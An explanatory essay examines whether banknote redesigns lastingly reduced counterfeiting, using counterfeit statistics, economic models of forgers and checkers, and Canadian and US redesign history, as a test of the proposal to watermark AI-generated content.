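# Whether better banknote security reduced counterfeiting, and what that implies for watermarking and detecting AI forgeries

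## The claim, and how counterfeit banknotes are counted

Central banks give banknotes security features that are hard to reproduce and quick to check. When forgers learn to imitate those features, or when good copying equipment becomes cheap, a central bank can issue a new series (notes that share a design and a set of features) and withdraw the old one. Several central banks also publish how many counterfeits are found each year, so there is a public record of counterfeiting before and after each redesign. That record is now relevant to AI models, which produce text, pictures, voices and video that people mistake for human work or recordings of real events. Some people who want such material marked cite banknotes as the precedent.

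In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2023) proposed borrowing from the fight against counterfeit money to deal with artificial people online. Dennett feared that they would play on human fears and anxieties until informed consent and democracy collapsed. The essay called the success against counterfeit money "limited but impressive", since fake notes remain a nuisance but hardly anyone inspects every $20 bill. Dennett's model was the EURion constellation, a pattern on many of the world's banknotes that colour photocopiers recognise. Computer scientists would put a similar, almost indelible pattern into AI output, and the makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that detects it and interrupts the message with a warning. Dennett conceded that the banknote system is not foolproof, but argued that it works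 because defeating it costs more than nearly any forger would gain.

Two months later the historian Yuval Noah Harari made a related comparison at the United Nations' AI for Good summit in Geneva. He warned that fake people threaten trust in society as fake money threatens trust in finance, according to *Tech execs should face ‘20 years in jail’ for letting A.I. bots* (Mollman, 2023) in *Fortune*. Dennett had relied on technology, but Harari wanted a law that would impose 20 years in prison on anyone who fakes people, or who runs a platform and takes no effective measures against fake people. An AI doctor would remain legal as long as patients know it is an AI. Currency law is stricter about manufacture but has milder penalties. In Britain it is already a crime to make a false note with the intention of passing it as genuine, or to hold the equipment for it, with a maximum sentence of ten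 years, according to the Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes*.

The argument from banknotes makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that better security features reduce counterfeiting, and that the rate stays down after forgers have had time to adapt. The second is that marking AI output would also lastingly reduce AI forgery. If the first claim is false, the banknote precedent doesn't support the second. Even if it is true, AI may differ, especially because a banknote's features show that it is genuine, whereas Dennett's mark would show that something is artificial.

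Dennett was right that counterfeiting is little more than a nuisance, at least in the United States. *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, a Federal Reserve paper by Ruth Judson (2025), puts the value of fakes passed on the public in fiscal year 2023 at $102 million. That is about 30 cents per resident, and credit card fraud costs over a hundred times as much. But we can't tell from the low level of forgery what keeps it low. The Bank of England designs new notes, but it also works with the cash industry, educates the public, sets standards for cash machines and co-operates with the police. It attributes the fall in British counterfeiting since 2019 to a combination of polymer notes, the withdrawal of paper ones, police action and the move to electronic payments. So a drop in counterfeiting after a redesign isn't enough to show that the redesign caused it.

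Dennett wrote of a "watermark", but engineers now use several techniques for the same job. An AI watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a generator (an AI model that produces text, images, audio or video) puts into its output so that software can recognise it later. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of the device or program that made or edited it. A detector is software that classifies content as AI-made or not from its appearance alone, without relying on any mark. The watermark in a banknote, called a "paper watermark" throughout, is unlike any of these. It is an image formed in the paper and visible against the light.

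### What a redesign changes

Most security features rely on effects that ordinary copying equipment reproduces badly. A printed image looks the same from every angle, so designers choose effects that change with the viewer's position or the light. *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security* (Murdoch and Laurie, 2004) gives the paper watermark as the simplest example, because it looks different when light shines through the note than when light falls on its surface. The European Central Bank's *The security features of the euro banknotes* explains that copying and printing do not easily reproduce the watermark, so a forger has to do extra work to fake it. Holograms contain microscopic structures that make their colour or image change as the note tilts. People can check the security thread, a strip embedded in the paper, by eye, and it can also carry elements for machines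 to read, according to the banknote manufacturer Giesecke+Devrient.

People can check a banknote's raised print by touch. Printers make it with intaglio presses, which few forgers own. The National Academies' *Is That Real?* (2006) used Secret Service data to sort counterfeit American notes from fiscal year 2005 by production method. Notes printed on intaglio presses, which the report attributes to state-sponsored forgers abroad, accounted for $1.4 million of the $56.2 million in counterfeits passed inside the United States.

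Other redesigns replace the paper. Australia has printed its notes on polymer, a plastic film, since 1992, and the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2019) describes their security features. A genuine note springs back when crumpled and has a transparent window that looks like part of the design. The original polymer $50 also has a see-through register, a star with four points printed on one side of the note and three on the other. The star is complete only when the two printings align exactly. The 2018 $50 has a clear window running from top to bottom, which contains a swan and a "50". When the holder tilts the note, the swan moves its wings and the "50" reverses direction. The other features are text too small for most people to read without a magnifying glass and ink that glows under ultraviolet light.

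Adding security features does not always make a banknote safer. Murdoch and Laurie observed that raised print over a paper watermark makes the watermark hard to see, and that a striking hologram can distract people from the other features. People also remember little of what a central bank teaches them, so a feature is worth including only if somebody will check it.

Those checks happen at three levels. At the public level, a cashier or customer has a few seconds, often in poor light and without equipment, and the European Central Bank teaches them to "feel, look and tilt" the note. At the machine level, an ultraviolet lamp at a till, a cash machine or a high-speed sorter checks for properties that the eye may miss. At the laboratory level, forensic specialists examine the note with sophisticated instruments and knowledge that the public lacks. The industry often uses a finer scale of four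 grades, which separates the simple tools used in shops from the covert sensors used in cash centres. The Reconnaissance glossary *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features* credits this scale to the European Central Bank. According to Murdoch and Laurie, the attacker wants the cheapest fake that survives the first inspection. A note that would fail every machine test can still be spent if a cashier accepts it.

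### From the printer to the statistics

A forger who prints a £20 note may use modest equipment. According to American figures for 2005, hobbyists and petty criminals using inkjet printers produced just over half of the counterfeit value passed domestically, and professionals using offset presses, the machines of commercial printing, produced most of the rest. The forger, or a passer who buys the fakes in bulk, then has to spend them, which is harder than it sounds. According to Judson, people who have taken a batch of fakes once grow wary of whoever supplied it, so a large operation has to spread its notes over ever more places and victims.

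The loss occurs when a shop accepts a counterfeit note and gives goods and real change for it. The fake is usually detected later, when the shop deposits its takings and a machine at a bank or cash centre sorts them. According to the Bank of England, the vast majority of counterfeits are found during this routine sorting, with fewer coming from the public, shops or police searches. Many have changed hands only once. Neither the Bank of England nor the Reserve Bank of Australia compensates whoever is left holding the note. The Reserve Bank's reason is that refunds would encourage forgery. When Australian banks and cash depots know who deposited a fake, they typically charge that customer for it.

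This rule has a cost for the statistics. A person who hands in a fake loses its face value for certain, while one who says nothing may not. In a survey by the Reserve Bank of Australia, about 20 per cent of people would keep a counterfeit or throw it away. A bank, too, can lose a fake from the record. Judson lists what may happen when one arrives at an American commercial bank:

- The bank misses it, and either pays it out again or sends it on to the Federal Reserve.
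- The bank spots it and reports it to the police and the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting.
- The bank spots it and gives it back to the depositor, which is illegal and very unlikely.
- The bank confiscates it and fails to report it, which is equally illegal and unlikely.

Most counterfeits are counted through reports, so the total depends heavily on where they are counted. The Secret Service receives about thirty times as many passed counterfeits as the Federal Reserve finds when it sorts notes.

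In Britain, suspect notes that reach the police go to the National Crime Agency and then, if they are counterfeit, to the Bank of England. In Canada, a forensic bureau of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) receives suspect notes from shops, banks and the public, and from the Bank of Canada, which finds them while processing notes. Australian examiners also group fakes that seem to share a production source, so that police can pursue the printer. A note is added to the yearly count once a laboratory confirms that it is counterfeit.

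### Passed, seized and parts per million

Officials count passed and seized counterfeits separately. A passed counterfeit is a fake that someone accepted as payment before anyone recognised it. A seized counterfeit is one that the authorities confiscated before it entered circulation. Judson relies on the passed count because only passed notes cost the public money, and because each of them fooled at least one person or machine. The second reason also makes the passed count better for judging a security feature.

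The numbers of passed and seized notes can differ greatly. The RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* records 42,204 passed and 154,622 seized notes in 2025. Seizures also vary sharply with police work. In British Columbia they rose from 751 notes in 2024 to 27,394 in 2025, while passed notes in the province roughly doubled. British figures are similarly uneven. The Bank of England's *Banknote statistics* lists hauls of more than 1,000 notes in a separate column, which held 536,000 fakes in 2019, compared with 455,000 in the main count. The main count fell slightly that year, but adding the two columns would make it look as if British counterfeiting had more than doubled. Australia's published total of detections, by contrast, includes seizures, which averaged 16 per cent of the total over the decade to 2019.

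Raw counts also grow with the number of notes that people hold, so central banks divide by it. The usual rate is parts per million, or ppm, which the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statistics* page defines as counterfeits detected for every million banknotes in circulation. Over a year:

ppm = (counterfeits found in the year ÷ genuine notes in circulation) × 1,000,000

The Bank of England counted about 200,000 counterfeits in 2025. It had 4,729 million notes in circulation at the end of February that year, which gives a rate of 42 ppm. The Bank's own figure is 0.0041 per cent, or 41 ppm. The difference probably comes from the denominator, since circulation grew to 4,984 million notes by February 2026 and dividing by the average of the two totals gives 41 ppm.

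A rate makes it possible to compare currencies of different sizes. The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports 444,000 fakes, more than twice the British number, but a rate of only 14 ppm. *Counterfeit currency*, an article in the Canadian police magazine Blue Line, gives 30 ppm as the highest rate the Bank of Canada considers tolerable. Duncan Reid criticizes the measure in *PPM Gives False Sense of Security About Counterfeiting*, arguing that only about a fifth of the notes in the denominator are used for payments.

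The Bank of England presents its 0.0041 per cent as the share of banknotes that were counterfeit, "less than 1 in 24,390". But the calculation divides the fakes found over a whole year by the number of notes that exist at one time, and the fakes do not all circulate at once. Judson's method estimates the number of fakes in circulation at a given moment by multiplying the number found per year by the fraction of a year that each one survives, which is roughly right. American investigators estimate that fakes survive about a month. If British fakes last as long, some 17,000 of them are in circulation at any time, or one note in about 280,000. Judson's best estimate for the United States, one fake for every 80,000 genuine notes, is also for a given moment, so it is not comparable with the British annual rate of 42 ppm.

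A national rate can also conceal large differences between denominations. Dividing the Bank of England's 2025 counts, which it rounds to the nearest thousand, by the notes in circulation that February gives:

| Denomination | Counterfeits found, 2025 | Genuine notes (millions) | ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | 2,000 | 391 | 5 |
| £10 | 15,000 | 1,258 | 12 |
| £20 | 178,000 | 2,755 | 65 |
| £50 | 5,000 | 325 | 15 |
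| All | 200,000 | 4,729 | 42 |

Nearly nine in ten British fakes imitate the £20 note, and the rate for the other three denominations together is about 11 ppm. Central banks often redesign one denomination at a time, so a new £5 could stop all counterfeiting of that note and barely change the national rate. The British counts also combine fakes of current notes with fakes of older designs. The Bank of Canada published its counts for 2016 to 2020 by series as well as by denomination, which allows a more direct test of whether forgers copied the new notes or kept copying the old ones.

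## How a security feature changes what forgers and checkers do

A new security feature can make a convincing fake more expensive to produce, a poor fake easier to spot, or both. Either effect should reduce counterfeiting, but forgers and the public then adjust. Some forgers give up and others improve their copies, while cashiers who rarely see a fake may stop checking. The number of fakes found after a redesign reflects the combined effect of the feature and these responses. In *Modelling the Counterfeiting of Bank Notes*, Fung and Shao (2011) reviewed the economic research on counterfeiting for the Bank of Canada and found a small number of theoretical models and almost no empirical work.

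In *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, Quercioli and Smith (2015) model forgers who decide whether to counterfeit and how good a fake to make, and recipients who decide how carefully to check each note. Some earlier models treated the chance of spotting a fake as fixed, so they could not show how a redesign changes people's vigilance.

### The forger's decisions

The model covers notes of a single face value, Δ. Anyone may become a forger. A forger expects to make x notes of quality q at a cost of c(q), and each improvement in quality costs more than the last. The forger also bears a legal cost ℓ, the expected loss from punishment. Quercioli and Smith treat this cost as unavoidable because, in their account, police eventually catch every counterfeiter.

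Only some of the fakes get into circulation. The verification rate, v, is the chance that a recipient notices a fake, and f(v) is the share of the forger's output that gets through. With no police, f(v) is simply 1 − v. Police seizures make it smaller. The forger's profit is therefore:

profit = Δ × x × f(v) − c(q) − ℓ

If forging is profitable, more people take it up, and if it loses money they leave. The model settles where profit is zero:

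Δ × x × f(v) = c(q) + ℓ

This zero-profit condition fixes how alert the public must be for forging to be barely worthwhile at a given quality.

The forger also has to choose that quality, and a better fake is harder to spot. To catch a share v of fakes of quality q, a recipient must spend effort e = q × χ(v), where χ(v) is the cost of reaching that rate against a fake of quality 1. A fake that is twice as good takes twice the effort to catch equally often. The forger keeps improving the fake until a further improvement would cost as much as it earns by getting more notes through. This gives the quality condition:

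q × c′(q) = −Δ × x × f′(v) × χ(v) ÷ χ′(v)

The prime marks stand for rates of change. c′(q) is the cost of a slight improvement in quality, χ′(v) is the cost of a slightly higher chance of catching a fake, and f′(v) is the change in the share that gets through when recipients catch slightly more. Since f′(v) is negative, the right-hand side is positive.

The two conditions together determine q and v. Neither condition depends on the number of fakes already in circulation, because forgers spend notes but never have to accept them.

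### The recipient's decision

Recipients care how many fakes are in circulation. Someone who accepts a note loses its value only if the note is fake, they don't notice, and the next person or bank to handle it does. If nobody else checked, a recipient could spend a fake like a real note. So the more carefully other people check, the more carefully each person should check.

The model calls the share of offered notes that are fake the counterfeiting rate, κ. The discovery rate, δ(v), is the chance that somebody finds a fake when its holder next tries to use it. With probability β the holder goes to a bank, which finds a fake with probability α. Otherwise the holder offers it to another member of the public, who finds it with probability v. So:

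δ(v) = βα + (1 − β)v

A recipient chooses the effort that minimises the cost of checking plus the expected loss, which is e + κ(1 − v)δ(v)Δ. One more unit of effort raises the chance of catching a fake by 1 ÷ (q × χ′(v)). When the note is fake, catching it saves δ(v) × Δ on average. Effort is at its best level when its cost equals this benefit, and rearranging that equation gives the counterfeiting rate:

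κ = q × χ′(v) ÷ (δ(v) × Δ)

The numerator is the marginal cost of checking, and the denominator is the discovery rate times the denomination.

This formula implies that forgers' profits determine how vigilant the public has to be, and that the counterfeiting rate settles at the level that keeps people that vigilant. If fakes became rarer, people would relax, forging would become profitable again, and new forgers would bring the rate back up. A note that is worth forging can therefore never be entirely free of fakes. Only notes worth no more than ℓ ÷ (x × f(0)) can be entirely free of them, where f(0) is the share of fakes that would get through if nobody looked, because a forger could not profit from those notes even then.

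American data give some support to the idea that people look harder at valuable notes. Quercioli and Smith found that the share of fakes that reach the Federal Reserve before anyone notices them falls steadily from the $1 note to the $50, even though fakes of the smallest notes are the crudest.

### What happens when a cost changes

The paper's second theorem predicts that when checking becomes easier, the counterfeiting rate falls. People put less effort into checking but catch a larger share of fakes, and forgers make worse fakes because extra quality does less to hide them.

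Higher penalties also lower the counterfeiting rate, but recipients put less effort into checking notes and catch a smaller share of the fakes they are offered. The quality of fakes also falls for the lowest and highest denominations, and for all denominations if an additional mathematical condition holds.

When forging gets cheaper, forgers make more and better fakes and recipients have to work harder to spot them, which is the opposite of what happens when checking gets easier. If the cost of slightly improving a fake falls by a larger percentage than the total cost of making one, recipients also catch a smaller share of fakes despite the extra work.

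A redesign can therefore change different parts of the model. A hologram that a cashier can check at a glance lowers χ. A feature that requires a rare machine to reproduce raises the forger's fixed costs, which is how Quercioli and Smith interpret Canada's switch to multicoloured notes in the 1970s. Many features both lower χ and raise fixed costs.

These predictions concern the counterfeiting rate, which nobody can observe. In the model, the published count of fakes depends on the counterfeiting rate multiplied by the discovery rate, and on how often notes change hands in a year. After a redesign that makes checking easier, there are fewer fakes in circulation but each is more likely to be found. The published count could therefore rise or fall, and Quercioli and Smith make no general prediction about it. They can predict that higher penalties lower the count, because both rates fall.

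### A worked example

Quercioli and Smith illustrate the model with simple formulas. The cost of quality is c(q) = q^A, the cost of checking is χ(v) = v^B, and there are no police, so f(v) = 1 − v. The two conditions on the forger then have an exact solution:

v = [AB ÷ (1 + AB)] × [1 − ℓ ÷ (xΔ)]

q^A = (xΔ − ℓ) ÷ (1 + AB)

The paper sets A = 5, B = 3, x = 2, ℓ = 10, α = 0.8 and β = 0.25. With these values AB ÷ (1 + AB) is 15/16, or 0.9375, which is the limit that the verification rate approaches as notes become more valuable. (A caption in the paper gives the limit as 0.8, but that does not follow from the formula.)

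For a note worth 20, the paper's equations give a verification rate of 0.9375 × 0.75, or about 0.70, and a quality equal to the fifth root of 30 ÷ 16, or about 1.13. As a check, the forger makes two notes and gets about 30 per cent of them through, which brings in 11.875. Subtracting 1.875 for quality and 10 for legal costs leaves zero profit.

The discovery rate is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.70, or about 0.73. The marginal cost of checking is 1.13 × 3 × 0.70², or about 1.68. Dividing 1.68 by 0.73 × 20 gives a counterfeiting rate of about 0.116.

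That would mean one note in nine is fake, whereas Quercioli and Smith put the real figure for dollar notes at about one in 10,000. The magnitudes are only illustrative. The example is useful for comparing what happens when one cost changes and the others stay the same:

| Case | Verification rate (v) | Quality (q) | Checking effort (e) | Counterfeiting rate (κ) | Fakes found each time notes change hands (δκ) |
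|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.70 | 1.13 | 0.39 | 0.116 | 0.084 |
| Checking costs half as much | 0.70 | 1.13 | 0.20 | 0.058 | 0.042 |
| Checking costs half as much and quality costs 1/32 as much | 0.70 | 2.27 | 0.39 | 0.116 | 0.084 |
| Legal cost doubles | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.11 | 0.062 | 0.034 |

If a redesign halves the effort needed to check a note at every level of vigilance, the counterfeiting rate and the total effort people spend on checking also halve. The quality of fakes and the verification rate stay the same, because the quality condition depends on the ratio of χ to χ′, and halving both leaves the ratio unchanged. This is a borderline case of the theorem, under which detection improves and fakes get worse when the ratio falls.

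Now suppose that forging technology improves until any given quality costs 1/32 of what it did. Forgers respond by making fakes that are twice as good, since 2 to the fifth power is 32. The counterfeiting rate returns to its pre-redesign level of 0.116, and people spend as much effort on checking as they did before the redesign.

The 32-fold figure depends on how steeply the cost of quality rises. If c(q) were q² instead of q⁵, a fourfold fall would erase the gain. The gain also shrinks gradually as the cost falls. In the original example, a tenfold fall brings the rate back up to 0.092. If the cost of quality halved every two years, the whole gain would be gone in ten, and the central bank would have to halve the cost of checking again every decade to keep the rate from rising above its old level.

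So in this model, a redesign lowers counterfeiting permanently only if forging does not keep getting cheaper. Otherwise the reduction is temporary, and how long it lasts depends on quantities that the theory does not provide.

Doubling the legal cost from 10 to 20 cuts the counterfeiting rate to about 0.062, nearly as much as halving the cost of checking. But recipients then catch only 47 per cent of fakes instead of 70 per cent, because there are fewer to worry about. As a result, the number of fakes found falls by 59 per cent while the number in circulation falls by only 46 per cent, so the published count would make the policy look more effective than it was.

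A security feature could produce the same figures. If every forger had to spend an extra 10 on a special press, that cost would enter the zero-profit condition in the same place as the penalty, but it would disappear as soon as forgers found a cheap substitute for the press. A larger fixed cost has a larger effect. A total fixed cost of 30 reduces the rate to 0.020, and at 40 a forger could not break even on this note even if every fake got through.

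In the same equations, counterfeiting varies by denomination because small notes earn forgers too little and large ones attract too much scrutiny. With the original costs, nobody forges a note worth 5 or less. The counterfeiting rate is 0.109 for a note worth 10, 0.116 for one worth 20, 0.072 for one worth 50 and 0.045 for one worth 100. The British rates for 2025 follow a similar pattern, peaking at the £20 note, but this is weak evidence for the model because the pattern could also arise if £20 notes change hands more often than the others.

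### When the central bank is a player

Quercioli and Smith take the design of the note as given. In Lengwiler's *A model of money counterfeits* (1997), the central bank chooses the design to minimise the cost of printing notes plus the public's expected losses from fakes, and the forger then does whatever is most profitable. In this model, there is either no counterfeiting or a great deal of it, depending mainly on the face value of the note.

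In Lengwiler's model, as Fung and Shao's review explains it, an expensive design is worth paying for only on valuable notes. The central bank makes those notes so costly to copy that forging them is unprofitable. On small notes, the public's losses are minor compared with the cost of a secure design, so the bank prints cheaper notes and forgers copy them in large numbers. A feature that makes forging somewhat more expensive but still profitable is therefore a waste of money in this model, whereas in Quercioli and Smith's model a slightly better feature slightly reduces counterfeiting.

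The evidence for Lengwiler's version is mixed. The American $1 note has barely changed in decades, which should attract forgers, but its low value makes it unattractive, as Quercioli and Smith would predict. Canada's most forged denomination in the early 2000s was the weakly protected $10, which fits Lengwiler's version, but after 2008 it was the $100, which does not. Britain has had some counterfeits in every denomination, which is also hard to reconcile with a strict choice between none and many. Lengwiler's result is more useful as a warning that the response to a security feature need not be proportional. If a redesign makes forging unprofitable, counterfeiting could collapse instead of declining gradually.

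### A model with the opposite result

*Counterfeit Quality and Verification in a Monetary Exchange* (Fung and Shao, 2011) partly contradicts Quercioli and Smith. In Fung and Shao's model, buyers choose between carrying genuine money and forging it, and sellers can pay a fixed cost to check what they receive. Sellers advertise their terms, and buyers decide where to shop. A seller who cannot tell a fake from a genuine note has to offer both kinds of buyer the same terms, so forgers can profit and fakes circulate alongside real money.

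In this model, a higher cost of checking reduces counterfeiting. Sellers earn money only from honest customers. If checking becomes more expensive, sellers can stay in business only when a larger share of their customers is honest, so the market settles with fewer forgers.

In Fung and Shao's model, making notes harder to forge can either reduce or increase counterfeiting. If the quality of fakes stays the same, fewer people forge. But forgers may cut costs by making worse fakes, and if sellers keep offering the same goods to customers whose notes they cannot verify, the share of forgers rises. In a version of the model where buyers cannot see whether a seller checks notes, costlier forging always leads to more counterfeiting. Fung and Shao conclude that a single measure may fail and that central banks do better to combine several, such as adding security features and making them easier to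 check.

Quercioli and Smith assume that forgers come and go while trade continues regardless. Fung and Shao let sellers enter and leave the market too, according to how many fakes they expect. Quercioli and Smith's assumption is more realistic at ordinary rates of counterfeiting. They argue that one fake in 10,000 notes has an infinitesimal effect on the value of money, and it is hard to imagine a shop closing because of it. Sellers do respond to a severe outbreak. Fung and Shao's review reports that in 2001 up to one in ten retailers in some parts of Canada put up signs refusing $100 notes, though they stayed in business.

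The contrary result is also fragile. Shao (2013), in *The Threat of Counterfeiting in Competitive Search Equilibrium*, pointed out that the earlier model placed no restrictions on what sellers believe about the customers a new offer would attract. Under more reasonable beliefs, a seller can deter forgers by offering slightly fewer goods for less money. Forgers go elsewhere because they pay with worthless paper and care only about the goods, while honest customers are happy to pay less. The model then has no counterfeiting, unless some buyers pick shops at random without seeing the offers. The journal version of the original paper, published under the same title (Shao and Fung, 2016), still concludes that fakes and genuine notes can coexist under certain conditions.

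The claim that easier checking could increase counterfeiting depends on assumptions that don't fit banknotes well, and Quercioli and Smith's prediction is the better guide. The advice to combine measures may still be right.

### Learning, old notes and different kinds of forger

Their model has limits. It assumes that a genuine note never fails a check, so recipients lose nothing through false alarms. It also treats each denomination separately and allows only one design of it in circulation, so a forger who cannot copy the new £20 cannot copy the old one or switch to the £10 instead. Green and Weber, whose work Fung and Shao's review summarises, studied what happens when old notes stay in use while new ones gradually replace them, and found that a more secure design may then not be enough on its own.

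All forgers in the model have the same abilities, but real forgers do not. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) divides counterfeiters into five classes, from people who paste new numbers onto a $10 note to state-sponsored printers who make their own watermarked paper. A feature may stop a teenager with an inkjet printer, the report's typical "opportunist", but do little to stop a criminal group with trained printers. The average quality of fakes could then rise after a redesign because the amateurs had dropped out, even if no individual forger had improved.

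The report also describes how a feature can act at different stages of a fake's life, by blocking production, making more attempts to spend the fake fail, or helping remove fakes already in circulation. The committee offered this model as an aid to thinking and warned against basing policy on it until someone had estimated its parameters, many of which were unknown.

Quercioli and Smith's model leaves out change over time, its most serious omission for judging whether a redesign has a lasting effect. It describes a steady state, in which new fakes exactly replace those that police, banks and the public remove. It can compare conditions before a redesign with those after everyone has adjusted, but it does not predict what happens in the years between. Its forgers also do not learn. If a forger discovers how to imitate a hologram, or a supplier starts selling imitation foil, the model can include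 this only as a fall in c(q) imposed from outside, whose date and size have to be observed. Such a fall can come quickly. According to the National Research Council, digital equipment accounted for less than 20 per cent of the American counterfeiting operations that the authorities shut down in 1995, and for 93 per cent in 2001.

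## Counterfeit rates before and after redesign in Canada and the United States

Forgers in Canada and the United States gained access to cheap scanners and colour printers at about the same time. Canada's counterfeiting rate rose about twentyfold between 1992 and 2004. The Bank of Canada then replaced its notes twice in a decade, and the rate fell sharply. US authorities have redesigned their notes one denomination at a time since 1996, and their two main measures of counterfeiting have moved in opposite directions.

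### Canada's colour notes and the relapse

An earlier Canadian redesign worked almost completely for a while. Between 1970 and 1976 the Bank of Canada replaced its notes with a multicoloured series called Scenes of Canada. Quercioli and Smith found that the passed rate then fell from its peak by 99 per cent for the $5, $10 and $20, 98 per cent for the $50 and 93 per cent for the $100.

The Bank introduced these notes one at a time, which makes the evidence much stronger, because a police campaign or a recession would have affected all five denominations at once. The coloured $20 came out in June 1970, followed by the $10 in November 1971, the $5 in December 1972, the $50 in May 1975 and the $100 in May 1976. Each denomination's passed rate peaked in the year of its own change or, for the $5, the year after. Measuring from a peak exaggerates any fall, because peaks are partly luck, but luck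 alone would not produce falls of at least 93 per cent in all five denominations. The late peaks of the $50 and $100 may also mean that forgers moved to the notes that were still easy to copy.

Quercioli and Smith call the effect temporary. Canada recorded 21,200 passed fakes in 1992 and 287,088 in 2006, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information with respect to the prevalence of counterfeiting*, while the number of genuine notes grew by only 38 per cent. The Bank's rate for 2006 implies a rate of a little over 20 ppm for 1992, below the 30 ppm the Bank now treats as tolerable. So counterfeiting was still modest some twenty years after the first colour notes, and rose later. The Bank blames the computer revolution. Forgers no longer needed a large press and a skilled printer, and most used inkjet printers and colour copiers, which could easily reproduce colour.

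The worst single case began in Windsor, Ontario, where in July 2001 one operation put about 63,000 fake $100 notes into circulation. There were 169 million genuine ones, so even if all the fakes had circulated at once, fewer than four $100 notes in 10,000 would have been counterfeit. Yet soon after the story reached the press, 15 per cent of retailers between Windsor, Toronto and Montréal put up signs refusing the $100 note, and shops elsewhere in Canada copied them. Five years later, many grocery chains, coffee shops and fast food restaurants still refused it.

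Their caution made some commercial sense. A grocer with a profit margin of 1 to 2 per cent has to sell $5,000 to $10,000 worth of goods to recover the loss from one fake $100 note, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2020). But the refusals also inconvenienced people with genuine $100 notes, and neither the number of fakes nor the money lost to them measures that harm.

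### The stripe that some new notes lacked

Passed counterfeits peaked in 2004 at 552,700 notes with a face value of 12.9 million Canadian dollars, according to the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006*. The rate was about 470 ppm, assuming circulation grew as fast in 2004 as in the next two years. Some notes of a new series, Canadian Journey, were already in use by then, so the peak might look like evidence that the redesign had failed.

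The first Journey notes lacked the features that later made the series hard to copy. In 2004 the Bank of Canada introduced a metallic holographic stripe, a paper watermark of the portrait, a colour-shifting thread woven into the paper and a see-through number. The Bank's counts by series distinguish an "original" from an "upgraded" Journey note only for the $5 and the $10, which first came out without the stripe. The $20, $50 and $100 had it from the start. The upgraded $5, issued on 15 November 2006, completed the change. Counterfeiting therefore peaked in the year the stripe first appeared, when most notes in people's wallets can't yet have had one.

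The rate then fell to 326 ppm in 2005 and 221 ppm in 2006. At the end of 2006, the Journey series made up 87 per cent of the notes in active circulation, excluding the newly upgraded $5. The Bank of Canada aimed for fewer than 100 ppm by 2009. Its *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* gives a rate of 45 ppm for that year, from 66,687 passed counterfeits. The rate had fallen 90 per cent in five years, before Canada issued any of its new polymer notes.

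The Bank credits the new notes but also police raids, stricter courts and more careful shops, and the national totals don't show how much each contributed. Comparing the two versions of the $10 provides a partial test, because they had the same face value, belonged to the same series and were subject to the same policing. From 2016 to 2020 Canada recorded 2,002 passed fakes of the original $10 and 620 of the upgraded one. Forgers, or at least the people spending their notes, apparently preferred the version without the stripe by about three to one, even though it was older and probably rarer by then. The Bank does not publish how many genuine notes of each version remained, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The ratio for the $5 was smaller, at 469 to 352.

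Forgers also overcame the stripe. In 2008, four years after the Bank introduced it, fakes of the striped $100 began to spread, mainly in Toronto and Montréal. By the end of 2019, Canadians had lost about $6.3 million to more than 63,000 of them, nearly as many notes as came out of Windsor. The public reaction was similar but milder, with 7 per cent of retailers in Toronto and 8 per cent in Montréal posting signs against the $50 or the $100.

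Despite this attack, far fewer fakes passed than in 2004, when the yearly total for fakes of all kinds was nearly nine times as high. The attack coincided with a shift towards larger notes. The average passed fake had a face value of $23 in both 2004 and 2006, and $51 in 2009. As a result, the total value of passed fakes fell by 74 per cent, while their number fell by 88 per cent. The stripe seems to have driven out much of the cheap forgery and left a smaller number of forgers who could profit from copying the most valuable note.

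### Polymer, and the return of the printing press

Canada began issuing its polymer Frontiers series in 2011. In Blue Line, RCMP Constable Michael Scott-Doornink partly credits the difficulty of copying polymer for the decline in counterfeiting since then. However, the rate had already fallen to 35 ppm in 2010, and at first it stayed there. The RCMP counted 62,418 passed fakes in 2014, up from 53,536 in 2010, but circulation had also grown, so the rate was again about 35 ppm.

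Polymer notes were nearly free of counterfeits in these years. Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate ‘extremely low’ for Canadian polymer notes* reports a rate of only 0.56 ppm for polymer when it made up 75 per cent of the notes in circulation. With fewer than two billion notes of all kinds in use, that means under a thousand polymer fakes a year. Nearly all the other fakes must have imitated paper notes. Even if the year's total was as low as 2015's 16,445, the lowest of the decade's second half, the remaining paper notes would have had a rate of more than 30 ppm, about sixty times that of polymer.

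Since both kinds of note circulated under the same police and courts, this is good evidence that polymer deterred copying. It is weaker evidence that polymer reduced counterfeiting overall, because forgers could keep imitating paper notes as long as shops accepted them. The national total fell by 74 per cent between 2014 and 2015, perhaps partly because a few large operations ended. The RCMP's count of toner-printed fakes, including both passed and seized notes, fell from 32,008 to 3,245 in that year, a faster change than public habits usually produce.

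Polymer's near-immunity did not last either. In 2016, there were about 6,500 fakes of polymer notes, 37 per cent of all passed counterfeits. By 2019 there were about 28,400, or 84 per cent. Some of this shift reflects the disappearance of paper notes, but the rate of polymer counterfeiting rose as well. Even if all 2,185 million notes in circulation in 2019 had been polymer, 28,400 fakes would mean 13 ppm, over twenty times the early figure.

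Many of these forgers had not mastered polymer. Scott-Doornink describes poor paper reproductions that people mistake for real money, and high-quality polymer fakes that investigators have found more recently.

The national rate fell again during the pandemic, when shops pushed customers towards other forms of payment, and reached 7 ppm in 2021. In 2024 it was 9 ppm, according to the Bank of Canada's *Currency*. The number of counterfeits passed nearly doubled from 22,478 in 2024 to about 42,200 in 2025. If circulation stayed about the same, the 2025 rate was roughly 17 ppm. That is within the Bank's limit of 30 ppm and far below the 2004 peak, but it is the highest rate since 2014.

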